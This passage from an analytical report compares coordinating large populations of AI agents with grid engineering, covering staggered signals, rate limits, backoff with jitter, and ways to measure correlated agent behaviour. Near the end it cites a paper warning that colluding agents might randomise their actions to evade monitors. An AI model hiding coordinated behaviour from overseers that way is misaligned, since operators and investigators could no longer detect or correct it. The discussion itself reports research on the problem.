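Unlike heaters, agents can also compare messages. A radio teleswitch ignores codes meant for other groups, but a deployer with 1,000 agents will receive every version of a staggered message and can pass them all to each agent. If the versions contradict each other, the agents may then all respond the same way again. Staggering is most dependable inside one firm, where the sender is also the deployer and nobody gains by defeating it.

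### Finding the right share and keeping it

The best share of agents to warn depends on how the population responds to each message, so an operator has to measure that response. In *Accommodating renewable generation through an aggregator-focused method for inducing demand side response*, Boait, Ardestani and Snape propose that an electricity supplier send trial signals to household control units and record how demand changes in each half hour. The supplier then fits a model of the response to these records and keeps updating it from meter readings. It can also send some households a blank signal to measure what demand would have been otherwise.

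An operator that sends different messages to two groups gets much of this information without extra effort, because it can observe both responses every day. In the two-road game, it would need to know only the share of each group that takes the less crowded road. The groups should be random samples of the agents, because otherwise differences between customers could be mistaken for responses to the messages.

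Small errors in the share add little travel time, because the extra time grows with the square of the imbalance. If 60% of drivers take one road instead of 50%, the average rises by 1.6 minutes. If 95% take it, the average rises by 32 minutes. So the operator can tolerate gradual changes in how a model responds, but it must quickly notice a reversal, which a model update can cause suddenly. If agents began to avoid the road with the shorter reported time, as GPT-6 Luna avoided the road in the tip, every group would favor the same road and no share of warned agents would balance the two.

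Correcting the signal for everyone at once can cause a new jam. Halfway through a run, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times, and the next morning 96% to 100% of the agents took the road that had been empty. The average travel time was 94 to 100 minutes, no better than before the switch. It fell to between 67 and 74 minutes after several more rounds. An operator could avoid most of the new jam by switching a few agents at a time, as a provider can return customers to an older model in stages.

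Operators have been phasing out the radio system since 30 June 2025 by switching off the signal for small groups of meters at a time, according to ScottishPower's *The Radio Teleswitch Service phase out*.

### Whether unequal information is fair

Customers may object that their agent received a worse message than someone else's. In the two-road game, the message an agent received made little difference to its travel time when the operator chose the share of warned agents well. Extending the mixing calculation to each group's travel time gives averages of about 58 minutes for the warned agents and 61 for the others when five of 20 agents are warned. With ten warned, the averages are about 70 and 56, and with 15 warned they are about 82 and 51. These estimates leave out daily variation, so real times would be somewhat longer. They suggest that a badly chosen share is both inefficient and unfair,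 mainly to the warned agents.

Giving people and agents the same information does not guarantee equal outcomes either. In the mixed groups, both received the same broadcast, but when there were 15 agents, the agents spent 36 minutes longer on the road than the people. If agents like these chose routes for real customers, those customers would spend longer on the road than people who chose for themselves.

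Fairness is harder to achieve when the options differ in quality, because a staggered signal, like a random draw, sends some customers to the worse one. The operator could rotate the groups so that the same customers do not always get the worse option, or charge more for the crowded option, as peak pricing does. Permanent groups can also tie people to one company. Ofgem's *The state of the market for customers with dynamically teleswitched meters* (2013) records the regulator's long-standing concern that households on remotely controlled heating tariffs have limited options for switching.

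Sending the warning to only a minority of drivers would also make it untrue, because it stated that many drivers would see "this same information". An operator can avoid misleading anyone by recommending a road to each driver. *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, 2023) studies private recommendations that drivers have no reason to disobey, given what they know. In the two-road game, if the operator openly assigns 25 drivers to each road, anyone who disobeys alone takes 61.6 minutes instead of 60. Such a recommendation still works if drivers know how the scheme operates, whereas a warning meant for a minority loses its effect if the others learn of it and respond in the same way.

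Customers should at least know that their agent may not receive the same messages as other people's agents. EDF Energy made a similar point about heating in a DCUSA (2014) consultation, warning that customers could face higher bills than they expected if they misunderstood how switching times had been changed or randomised.

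## Ramp limits on devices and rate limits on agents

When a power cut ends, voltage returns to every building on the line at once. Grid engineers cannot stagger that signal, so they limit how fast equipment may respond to it. Online services use a related tool, rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send in a given time. Companies that host AI models already apply rate limits to the agents that call those models.

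### Returning to service after a power cut

An outage removes load diversity. Water heaters and ovens normally switch on at different times, but after a power cut their thermostats may all turn them on at once. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes this surge, known as cold load pickup, in a March 2023 guideline. Solar panels make the surge worse because they reconnect only after a delay, so the grid must first carry the whole load.

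The rules for small generators and batteries are in IEEE 1547-2018, an engineering standard whose text the Bureau of Indian Standards hosts. By default, a unit returns as follows:

- It stays off until voltage and frequency are back in their normal ranges, and then waits another 300 seconds. The wait is adjustable from 0 to 600 seconds.
- It then raises its output evenly over 300 seconds, in steps of no more than 20% of its rated power. The ramp is adjustable from 1 to 1,000 seconds.
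- If all the units on a site total less than 500 kVA, each may skip the ramp and go straight to full output after an additional random delay of up to 300 seconds, also adjustable from 1 to 1,000.

The wait presumably stops units from reconnecting to a supply that is about to fail again. It doesn't make their return more diverse, because every unit on the line starts its wait at about the same moment. NERC notes that most older units, which have the wait but no ramp, come back almost simultaneously. The resulting jump is dangerous when operators are restarting a blacked-out region and have to keep production and demand closely matched. The ramp and the random delay prevent it.

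Suppose 1,000 homes have 5 kW of solar panels each. If they all reconnect after the same wait, 5 MW returns at once. With random delays of up to 300 seconds, about 1 MW returns each minute, the same rate as a single 5 MW plant on its ramp. A large operator can slow down its own output, and many small ones can produce a similar ramp through random delays. A rule for agents could likewise have a company with 5,000 agents restart them at a steady pace and a household with one agent draw a random delay.

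Agents also have an equivalent of cold load pickup, because work piles up while a service is down. If a service normally receives 1,000 requests a minute and can handle 1,500, a 30-minute outage leaves a backlog of 30,000. Clearing it with the spare capacity of 500 a minute takes an hour, so agents that spread their return over five minutes would still overload the service.

### Quotas and the token bucket

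Agents reach a hosted model through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. Providers typically limit how many requests each account can send and how much text it can process per minute. A program that exceeds either limit receives an error code, usually 429 ("too many requests").

A common way to enforce such a limit is the *token bucket*. The tokens are counters, not the pieces of text that language models process. A simple version works like this:

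1. Each account has a bucket that holds up to ten tokens and starts full.
2. The service adds one token a second and discards any that don't fit.
3. Each request uses up one token.
4. If the bucket is empty, the service refuses the request or makes it wait.

An account that has been idle can send ten requests at once and then one a second. In any period of *t* seconds it can send at most 10 + *t* requests, or 70 in a minute.

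A request rate corresponds to electrical power, so a rate limit caps the level of demand, as a main fuse does, whereas a ramp limit caps how quickly demand rises. The size of the token bucket determines how large a jump the service allows. A bucket that holds only one token spaces out the requests of one account, but it has no effect on when different accounts send theirs.

### Why backoff needs jitter

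Programs usually retry a refused request. Under *exponential backoff*, they double the wait after each failure. This relieves the server, but programs that failed together also retry together. The table follows a pattern described in tianpan.co's *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (2026), with simpler numbers. A hundred agents each send a request in the same second to a server that can handle 20 a second, and those refused wait 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds between attempts.

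| Time (seconds) | Requests | Served | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 7 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The server receives 300 requests for 100 jobs and is idle in 11 of the 16 seconds. Backoff has moved the waves of requests further apart but has not broken them up. If each of the 80 agents that the server refused at the start waited a random time of up to ten seconds instead, about eight would return each second, and the server could handle nearly all of them on their second attempt.

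The ten-second window works here because its length suits 80 agents and this server's capacity. Real clients don't have either figure, but if the random window doubles after each failure, it grows until the server can handle the load. Backoff sets the length of the window, and jitter spreads the requests within it. A car charger's fixed 600-second window cannot adapt this way.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has recommended combining exponential backoff with jitter since Brooker (2015), *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*. A 2023 update to that article says that most of the software libraries AWS gives its customers now include both. Making jitter a default matters because most developers would never think to add it. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) also recommends limiting the number of retries. The default mode described in AWS's *Retry behavior* never delays a first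 request, so it can spread out agents only after their first surge has hit the server. An optional "adaptive" mode can delay the first request too.

Limiting retries matters because they multiply across layers. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a customer's request that passes through five services, each of which tries three times. If the database at the end starts failing, its load can rise 243-fold (3⁵). The article therefore recommends retrying at only one point. It also describes a token bucket for retries, which AWS added to its libraries in 2016. Programs retry freely while tokens last, then only at a fixed rate. Agents can add another layer of retries, because a language model that reads an error message may call the tool again. If the tool's library, the agent's framework and the model each try three times, one task can produce 27 requests.

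For scheduled work, AWS gives each machine a fixed delay, which is a per-unit offset. If a service is overloaded, the overload then recurs in the same pattern, so engineers can find its cause more easily. Fixed delays would suit agents that prepare a daily report at 8 a.m., since each could always run at its own slightly later time, such as 8:07, without losing anything.

### Coding agents that shared one account

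Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) report in *HIVEMIND* that on 15 April 2026 they started 11 coding agents at once on a single Anthropic account. Three died, two from connection resets and one from a server error. Each of the three had processed about 45,000 tokens, which were wasted because the agents could not resume. The team attributes the survival of the other eight to luck, as their requests happened to be staggered, and claims that starting the agents five seconds apart would have saved all 11.

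That claim is plausible but untested. The incident occurred in a single run, and the errors were not quota refusals, so a fault in the agents' shared network proxy could also explain them.

The six-member team then built HiveMind, a program that sits between the agents and the provider and controls when requests go out. In tests on a simulated provider with 10 to 50 agents, 73% to 100% of the agents failed without it and 0% to 18% failed with it. Of HiveMind's functions, automatic retries had the largest effect. Seven of 11 agents failed when retries were switched off, and nine failed when HiveMind only limited the number of simultaneous requests. The tests did not include a simpler alternative, in which each agent retries with its own backoff and jitter. When the team ran two models on its own computers, none of the ten agents failed with or without HiveMind, because those servers queue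 excess requests instead of refusing them.

HiveMind includes a true ramp limit. While responses are fast enough, it periodically raises the number of simultaneous requests it allows by half a request, and after an error it halves the number. If the limit falls from ten to five, it takes ten increases to recover. IEEE 1547-2018 also makes recovery slower than shutdown. A generator must stop within two seconds if the operator withdraws permission to run, but by default it takes ten minutes to return to full output.

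HiveMind's retry formula is risky for independent agents to copy because they could end up retrying together. The wait is the doubled backoff plus a random amount no larger than the first backoff, up to a fixed maximum. If the first backoff is one second, a later wait might fall between 8 and 9 seconds, so the retries still bunch within a second. Once the backoff reaches the maximum, every wait is identical. HiveMind also drops the random amount if the provider specifies when to retry. This does little harm inside HiveMind, which queues the retries. A provider can help independent agents by giving each refused client a different retry time, which is a form of staggered signal.

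### How the design of a team of agents creates bursts

The way a deployer organises its agents can also create surges. Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems*, had four agents discuss tasks in three arrangements, 500 times each, and recorded when the agents called the model. In the sequential arrangement, the agents spoke in turn. In the star, one agent proposed a solution and the others reviewed it at the same time. In the full mesh, all the agents messaged each other at once.

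| Measure | Sequential | Star | Full mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per second, on average | 0.208 | 0.209 | 1.366 |
| Calls less than 50 ms after the previous one | 0% | 54.9% | 38.2% |
| Most calls in progress at once | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The sequential and star teams each made about 12.5 calls a minute, so a per-minute quota would limit them equally, although only the star team sent its calls in bursts. A standard assumption in capacity planning, that calls arrive at random at a steady average rate, fit all three patterns poorly. The typical call took 8.7 seconds in the star team and 4.9 in the sequential team. The bursts may not be the only reason for the difference, because the star team's calls also contained 50% more text.

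Lamagna and colleagues used one small model, one agent framework and one computer, and they warn that the exact values will not carry over to other systems. Bursts should still occur elsewhere, because software that starts several agents at once sends several requests at once. When one deployer controls the whole team, a simple remedy is to start the reviewers a second apart, which would add a few seconds to each round.

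### A shared reserve that four agents drained

Spreading requests over time does not help if the total is too high. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated four households that shared an energy reserve, each run by a copy of the same model (GPT, Gemini or Grok). The agents had to maintain their own electricity supply and could not communicate. Each round, they could save energy, cut their use, add to the reserve or draw from it. The prompt warned them that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity.

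The reserve refilled fastest when half full and not at all when empty. After using their own solar power, the four households together still needed 11 kWh a round. When the reserve could refill by at least 11 kWh a round, the agents kept it at a healthy level. When it could refill by at most 9.17 kWh, the agents drained it almost completely within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs, and the households then had to buy more power from the utility. More reasoning greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini but not for GPT or Grok.

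The team calculated that a sustainable policy was available but did not test a remedy. An obvious one would be to cap each agent's draw at a quarter of 9.17 kWh, or 2.29 kWh a round. Each household would have to make up the remaining 0.46 kWh by using less or adding some of its surplus to the reserve. The cap should be slightly lower than 2.29 kWh, because once the reserve falls below half, every overdraw also reduces the next refill.

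The simulation did ration the reserve, cutting all requests by the same proportion when too little was left, but by then it was too late. A token bucket refills at the same speed even when empty, so a customer who exhausts a quota soon has it back. A resource that recovers more slowly the emptier it gets needs a limit that takes effect long before the resource runs out.

### What quotas leave uncovered

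A quota lowers each account's peak but not the coincidence factor, because all the accounts can still peak together. Suppose 10,000 accounts may each send 60 requests a minute but normally send one every ten minutes, or about 17 a second in total. If a price alert prompts every account to send one request in the same second, the service receives 600 times its usual load, even though each account has used only a sixtieth of its quota for that minute.

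The IEEE ramp also applies site by site, but it avoids this weakness because if every site takes at least 300 seconds to reach full output, so does the whole fleet. A single request cannot ramp up, so the nearest equivalent for agents is a random delay, which the standard allows for small units and British law requires for car chargers. The service can also limit the number of requests it handles at once across all accounts and queue the rest. This protects its servers from any surge of ordinary requests, but customers have to wait.

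A model provider's quota protects the provider's own servers. If 10,000 agents each make one call to a model and then order from the same shop, the provider's traffic may be normal while the shop's website crashes. A single call can also produce a script that sends thousands of requests to another website. Websites therefore need their own limits, but these do not stop agents from all choosing the same product.

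Fixed limits also slow useful work. Fifty agents that make ten calls each need ten minutes under a shared quota of 50 calls a minute, even at night when the servers are nearly idle. Jobs under HiveMind also took longer than uncontrolled runs, though partly because most uncontrolled agents had failed early. A limit that follows the server's response time, like HiveMind's, wastes less capacity than a fixed one. The grid's 300-second wait has a similar drawback, because it keeps solar panels off when cold load pickup is at its worst.

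Finally, an operator can get ten quotas by opening ten accounts. Under IEEE 1547-2018, all the generators on a site are counted together, so an owner cannot avoid the ramp by installing many small units. Accounts are easier to split because a second grid connection is expensive, while a second account may need only another email address. Providers can make splitting harder by tying quotas to a verified company or payment method, but thousands of households that each run one agent would still have thousands of legitimate quotas.

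## Measuring how far agents act together

Quotas, delays and random draws are worth using only where agents would otherwise act together. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* showed that nobody can tell whether they would by watching a single agent. Grid engineers can meter the transformer and express the result as a coincidence factor. Measuring agents takes several such numbers, because agents can coincide in when they act, what they choose and how they go wrong.

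### Coincidence in time, choice and error

| Coincidence in | Calculation | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Actions in the group's busiest minute, divided by the sum of each agent's own busiest minute | The time of every action and a label for each agent | The website or service the agents use, or the provider for calls to a model |
| Choice | Share of agents that take the most popular option | Each agent's choice and the options it had | The marketplace, or a deployer for its own agents |
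| Error | Share of agents that give the same wrong answer | Every answer and the correct one | Researchers who run tests, but seldom anyone in live use |

Suppose 10,000 agents each place one order a day. Each agent's busiest minute contains one order, so the individual peaks add up to 10,000. If all the orders arrive in the same minute, the coincidence factor is 1. If each agent picks its minute at random, the busiest minute of the day has about 17 orders and the factor is about 0.0017. The factor also depends on the counting interval. Orders that arrive evenly over one minute give a factor of 1 when counted by the minute but about 0.017 when counted by the second, so a service should count over the time it takes to become overloaded.

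Providers have the times of all calls to their models, but not always a label for each agent. The coding-agent requests in *SMetric* (2026) carried no session identifier and had to be grouped into sessions afterwards. Outside researchers have less data. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), which released records of 6.12 billion requests, notes that some earlier public datasets leave out the user identifiers needed to calculate individual peaks. *TraceLab* (2026) reports that most public records cover chat or code completion and do not show how a coding agent's requests fit together. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), a two-week sample from a large agent platform, activity rose and fell with the day and the week. Some agents are therefore active at the same time because people work the same hours, not because the agents react alike.

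Coincidence in choice is easier to calculate because a marketplace already records who bought what. If 1,000 agents choose at random among ten equal suppliers, the most popular one gets 11% or 12% of the orders. If they all choose the same one, it gets 100%. Deployers can look for the same pattern in their agents' tool calls. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined a day of logs from three deployed applications, including a search agent with 141,376 sessions, and found many repeated tool requests across sessions. This is only weak evidence that the agents choose alike, since the customers may have asked similar questions.

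Coincidence in error is the hardest kind to measure in live use, because measuring it requires knowing the right answer. Unlike a benchmark question, a shopping agent's choice of printer paper has no answer key.

### Why correlated agents do not average out

The other common measure is the pairwise correlation ρ, which runs from 0 for agents that choose independently to 1 for agents that always make the same choice. It shows how a population's total demand changes as the population grows.

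Let each of *N* agents either act or not act in a given minute, let σ² be the variance of one agent's action, and let every pair of agents have correlation ρ. Each pair then has covariance ρσ². The variance of the total is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances:

Var(total) = *N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

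The term (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* comes from each agent's individual deviations, and it shrinks as the population grows because those deviations cancel. The term ρσ² comes from what the agents have in common. It does not depend on *N*, so adding agents cannot reduce the variance below it.

Suppose each of 10,000 agents acts with probability 0.1 in a given minute. Then σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and about 1,000 agents act in an average minute. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation is 30 agents, and the number acting will nearly always be between 900 and 1,100. If ρ is 0.05, the standard deviation is about 671 agents. The table shows the standard deviation as a share of the population, in percentage points.

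| Agents | Independent | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 6.7 |

A correlation ρ of 0.01 would be hard to notice between two agents, but among 10,000 it makes the swings in their total ten times larger than if they acted independently. The average of *N* correlated agents varies as much as the average of *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is about 20 for 10,000 agents with ρ of 0.05. As *N* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 any number of agents is equivalent to at most two independent ones. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) makes this point about using AI agents to check one another.

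A marketplace can estimate ρ from the variation in its totals. If the standard deviation is 671 where independent agents would give 30, the variance is about 500 times as large, and subtracting 1 from that ratio and dividing by *N* − 1 gives ρ = 0.05. The marketplace doesn't need to know any agent's identity or model, but it does need to know how many agents could have acted, which the operator of an open website may not know.

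Correlation is also undefined when agents' choices never vary. In the two-server experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose server A every time, so their correlation could not be calculated, although the coincidence in choice was 1 and three of the nine jobs failed. An audit should therefore report both correlation and coincidence in choice.

### Seven models and a simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured ρ between language models that trade a financial asset. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios and averaged each model's five answers to each one. The scenarios varied the gap between the price and the asset's true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. Traders who see an underpriced asset should all buy it, and their agreement helps to correct the price. They therefore subtracted the part of each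 model's trades that the price gap explained and correlated the remainder for all 21 pairs.

These remainders were more strongly correlated when the two models had higher general capability, measured by either the MMLU-Pro test or ratings from the Chatbot Arena website. Sharing a provider did not predict the correlation. Mixing many models of this kind could lower the variance only to a floor of 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model, which implies an average ρ of nearly 0.5.

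The result about providers is weaker than it looks. The appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so whichever seven the team used, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider. With so few, the study could miss even a sizeable effect. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence for the effect of capability. Averaging five answers removes much of the randomness from sampling, so the single decisions a market receives are probably less correlated than the averages.

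Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of one model traded alongside "noise traders", simple programs that bought and sold at random. The agents' agreement did no harm here because they were right about the asset's value, and the price stayed closer to that value as their share of the traders grew. With no noise traders left, the average gap between the price and the true value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model, and was smallest for the model that traded most aggressively when it saw a gap.

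In another version, every agent read eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the gap between price and value reached five to seven times its size in a market with only noise traders. Every order had moved the price towards the true value under neutral commentary, but under the misleading commentary only 68% did for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding more agents made the error larger, as expected from the variance floor when all agents share the same mistake.

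This was close to a worst case. The commentary was unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so some of them may have just followed an instruction. The noise traders did not read it, so it could not mislead them. Each condition had only three runs, and each run used copies of a single model, so the simulation did not test whether a mixture of models would do better. The team did not vary the population size to test the floor directly, and it notes that real markets contain several related assets and traders who adapt.

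The appendix explains why mixing models should help only partly. It splits the remainder into a part that models of one family share, a part that all agents share because they are in the same situation, and a part specific to each agent. If these make up 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance, the correlation is 0.5 between two agents from the same family and 0.2 between two from different families. Mixing families reduces only the family part. Misleading commentary that all agents read increases the part they all share, and no choice of models can remove that part.

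### A hiring vendor's records

Evidence from real deployments is scarce because one company seldom sees decisions made for many others. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 from pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play online games. The software is not a language model, but many employers relied on one vendor, much as many AI deployers rely on one model provider.

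The team compared the share of people rejected everywhere with the share expected if each employer had decided independently. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, independent decisions would reject about one applicant in 6,000 from all ten, though the positions these people applied for may have been more selective than average. The team's own comparison used each position's actual rejection rate and also found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

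Each employer could see only its own rejections, so it could not detect the pattern. Pymetrics could, because each applicant had one identifier across all employers. A marketplace audit of AI agents would need something similar, such as a permanent code for each agent that doesn't reveal its owner. The data agreement also barred pymetrics from editing or vetoing the research.

### What counts as independent

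An applicant may be rejected ten times because ten related programs share a flaw, or because the applicant is a poor match for all ten jobs. The comparison with independent employers cannot separate these explanations, because it accounts for how selective each position is but not for how strong each applicant is. Bommasani and colleagues checked their method on a study that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and the results matched what independent employers would produce. But the applications in that study were designed to be about equally attractive, so the check could not show how differences in applicant strength affect the method.

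The same problem affects tests of language models. Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones correctly, and half the questions are hard, so each model is right 70% of the time. Even if their answers are independent within each difficulty level, they will both be right or both be wrong on 70.5% of questions, with a correlation of about 0.3. A calculation that assumed independence and used only the 70% average would predict 58%.

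*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tested how much this matters by reanalysing results from 72 models on one benchmark and 451 on another. When the team allowed for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. Garg had also worked on the earlier *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which found models repeating each other's wrong answers.

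This does not show that the models are independent, because the estimate of difficulty comes from the models themselves. If all of them fail a question for the same bad reason, the method treats the question as hard. For example, OpenAI's models looked almost uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, and the correlation appeared only when the team added models from other companies. The team also proves that a flexible enough definition of independence can explain away any pattern of agreement. It advises evaluators to justify their baseline in advance, include varied models and questions, and report whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines.

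Two of the findings on correlation look less firm in this light. Ross and colleagues subtracted only the response to the price gap, so their measure also counts it as correlated behaviour when capable models all react sensibly to analysts' views. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. But the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who said 50% for every event would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any knowledge or bias. The paper compares its figure with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from a different study that used different questions.

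The right baseline depends on what the measurement is for. A booking site that receives 10,000 requests at once will crash whether the agents share a flaw or have all found an excellent offer, so its operator needs to measure the raw coincidence, as a grid engineer does. Someone who wants to know whether using different models would help has to separate agreement caused by shared models from agreement that any sensible agents would show.

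### Choices that users leave to the model

Two agents can also resemble each other in ways that don't matter. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to Kaggle machine-learning contests between 2019 and mid-2026. He compared the words and symbols in entries to the same contest, and used a neural network to compare what the code was meant to do. Since the release of ChatGPT, the code has become more alike in wording, but he found no significant narrowing in approach.

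The wording converged most in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts, but the choice of machine-learning method did not converge. Burtch attributes this to contestants specifying the method in their instructions and leaving the rest to the AI, whose defaults then recur across their work. If that is right, shopping agents should make the same choice most often on details their customers don't mention. For example, two people who ask an agent for "printer paper" may get the same brand more often than two who name a weight, a price and a delivery date.

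His clearest example is the seed that programs often set when they use random numbers. A traditional choice is 42, a joke from a comic novel. By May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a seed used 42, up from roughly 42% when ChatGPT appeared. This is harmless in a contest, but AI coding assistants that write the random-delay code for thousands of agents might give them all the same seed.

The study is limited as evidence about agents because people directed the work and chose what to publish, and because a contest rewards original solutions. Burtch expects more uniform approaches in routine work, where nobody gains by being different. The study also shows only a correlation with AI use, although entries whose comments looked machine-written were more likely to use 42.

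### Rare events that an average hides

Two populations with the same ρ can have very different risks. This can happen even if both have 10,000 agents, an average probability of acting of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.05, as in the earlier example.

- In population A, a shared daily rhythm changes the probability of acting. Half the time it is about 0.033 and half the time about 0.167, so roughly 330 or 1,670 agents act.
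- In population B, about 950 agents act independently on an ordinary occasion. But about once in 181 occasions, a shared alert makes all 10,000 act.

Both populations have the same average and the same standard deviation of 671. A service built for 2,000 requests can handle A indefinitely but fails badly whenever the alert reaches B. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* points out that a pairwise correlation determines only the average and the variance, so it can put an upper limit on the chance of a common failure but can't determine the exact chance.

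A short test would probably miss B's problem. A panel of 64 randomly chosen occasions has a 70% chance of containing no alert, and the measured correlation would then be close to zero. Creating the rare event on purpose, as Ross and colleagues did with their misleading commentary, takes fewer tests than adding more random occasions. An operator could send a test population a false price, a service outage or an urgent security notice, record what share of the agents respond, and report that result separately from the average.

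A measure can also miss synchronised subgroups. In simulations from *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, one way of presenting the data often led GPT agents to gather in two groups on opposite sides of the circle. Hardly any agent was moving on its own, but the usual measure of alignment was low because the two groups cancelled out. Detecting the split required a second measure. Two opposed groups might be harmless in a market if one buys while the other sells, but two groups that order from a shop in different minutes still create two surges.

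### When a measurement expires

A street's coincidence factor changes slowly, as households buy new appliances, but the factor for a population of agents may change faster because synchronisation can depend on the model and the data format. A measured value therefore applies only to the model version, prompt and input format tested, and should be measured again when any of them changes.

The average ρ can change even if no individual agent does. With the illustrative correlations of 0.5 within a model family and 0.2 between families, a large population split evenly between two families has an average ρ of 0.35. If one family's share grows to 90%, the average rises to about 0.45.

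Repeating a laboratory test takes little work. The panel that Ross and colleagues used takes 320 answers per model, and if testers keep the other models' answers, they need only the new model's answers after an update. Testers could run the test before every release, and providers could publish the result with the model's version number. However, the testers would have to guess the prompts that deployers use.

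Records from live use show the effect of the real prompts but are harder to obtain and interpret. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes obstacles to monitoring agents for secret cooperation that also apply here. The agents belong to different companies, privacy rules and commercial secrecy restrict access, and there may be no reliable picture of normal behaviour. The paper also warns that agents might add noise to their actions to escape detection. This would hinder an investigator looking for a price cartel but help an operator worried about overload, since agents that randomise to look independent also spread out their demand.

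Ross and colleagues call for audits of correlation across populations of agents, in addition to the standard tests of single models. Such an audit could use the laboratory panel to find out before release whether two models react alike to a false report, and a marketplace's live records to find out whether enough agents use those models at the same time for the similarity to matter.

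## Limits on vendor share and requirements for model diversity

If an audit shows that agents on one model all accept the same false report, the obvious remedy is to spread the agents over several models. European governments are having a similar debate about solar inverters, because a few manufacturers can reach most of the continent's solar plants over the internet. A limit on each vendor's share would confine the effects of a fault, update or break-in at one vendor to part of the fleet.

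### How many gigawatts one manufacturer can reach

The danger at 50.2 Hz came from a setting that every manufacturer took from the same rule. Newer inverters can also act together because many take commands and software updates from their manufacturer's servers. The manufacturer, a hacker who controls those servers, or a government that pressures the manufacturer can change thousands of plants at once.

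*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a DNV report for the trade association SolarPower Europe, concludes that a targeted compromise of 3 GW of solar inverters could have significant implications for the European grid, and that over a dozen manufacturers each control far more than that. DNV estimated how much each manufacturer controls from the roughly 350 GW of inverters shipped to Europe between 2015 and 2023, assuming that a manufacturer can remotely control 70% of what it has sold. Huawei shipped 114 GW, so under this assumption it can control about 80 GW. DNV counts seven manufacturers that can control more than 10 GW and 13 that can control more than 5 GW. Applying the 70% assumption to the shipments in DNV's chart gives six and 12, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the 70% figure.

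Outsiders cannot check the 3 GW figure, because DNV put its scenarios and detailed results in a confidential appendix. The public part is reassuring about a simple loss of generation. When two French nuclear plants shut down together in 2023, the grid lost 2.66 GW and its frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz. DNV worries more about voltage. An attacker who made many inverters repeatedly raise and lower the local voltage might trigger the protective devices of larger power stations nearby. DNV does not know how well the grid's voltage controls would counteract this.

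If 3 GW is the right threshold, a manufacturer that can reach 70% of its inverters could sell at most 4.3 GW, so vendor share would have to be capped at about 1.2% of the European total. Europe would then need at least 82 manufacturers of equal size. A 20% cap would still let five companies control 49 GW each.

### What the European restrictions limit

The European Parliament's *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid* (2025) records a May 2025 question to the European Commission about why it treated Huawei as a risky supplier of 5G networks but took no action on inverters. In April 2026 the Commission used internal guidelines for European financial institutions to restrict inverters from "high-risk" suppliers in solar and storage projects that receive EU funding, according to pv magazine's *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar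 deployment* (2026). pv magazine Deutschland's *Chinesische Wechselrichter und Batteriezellen* (2026) reports that a spokesperson explained the guidelines publicly on 4 May. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the restrictions to reduce solar and storage installations in the EU by 3% between 2027 and 2030.

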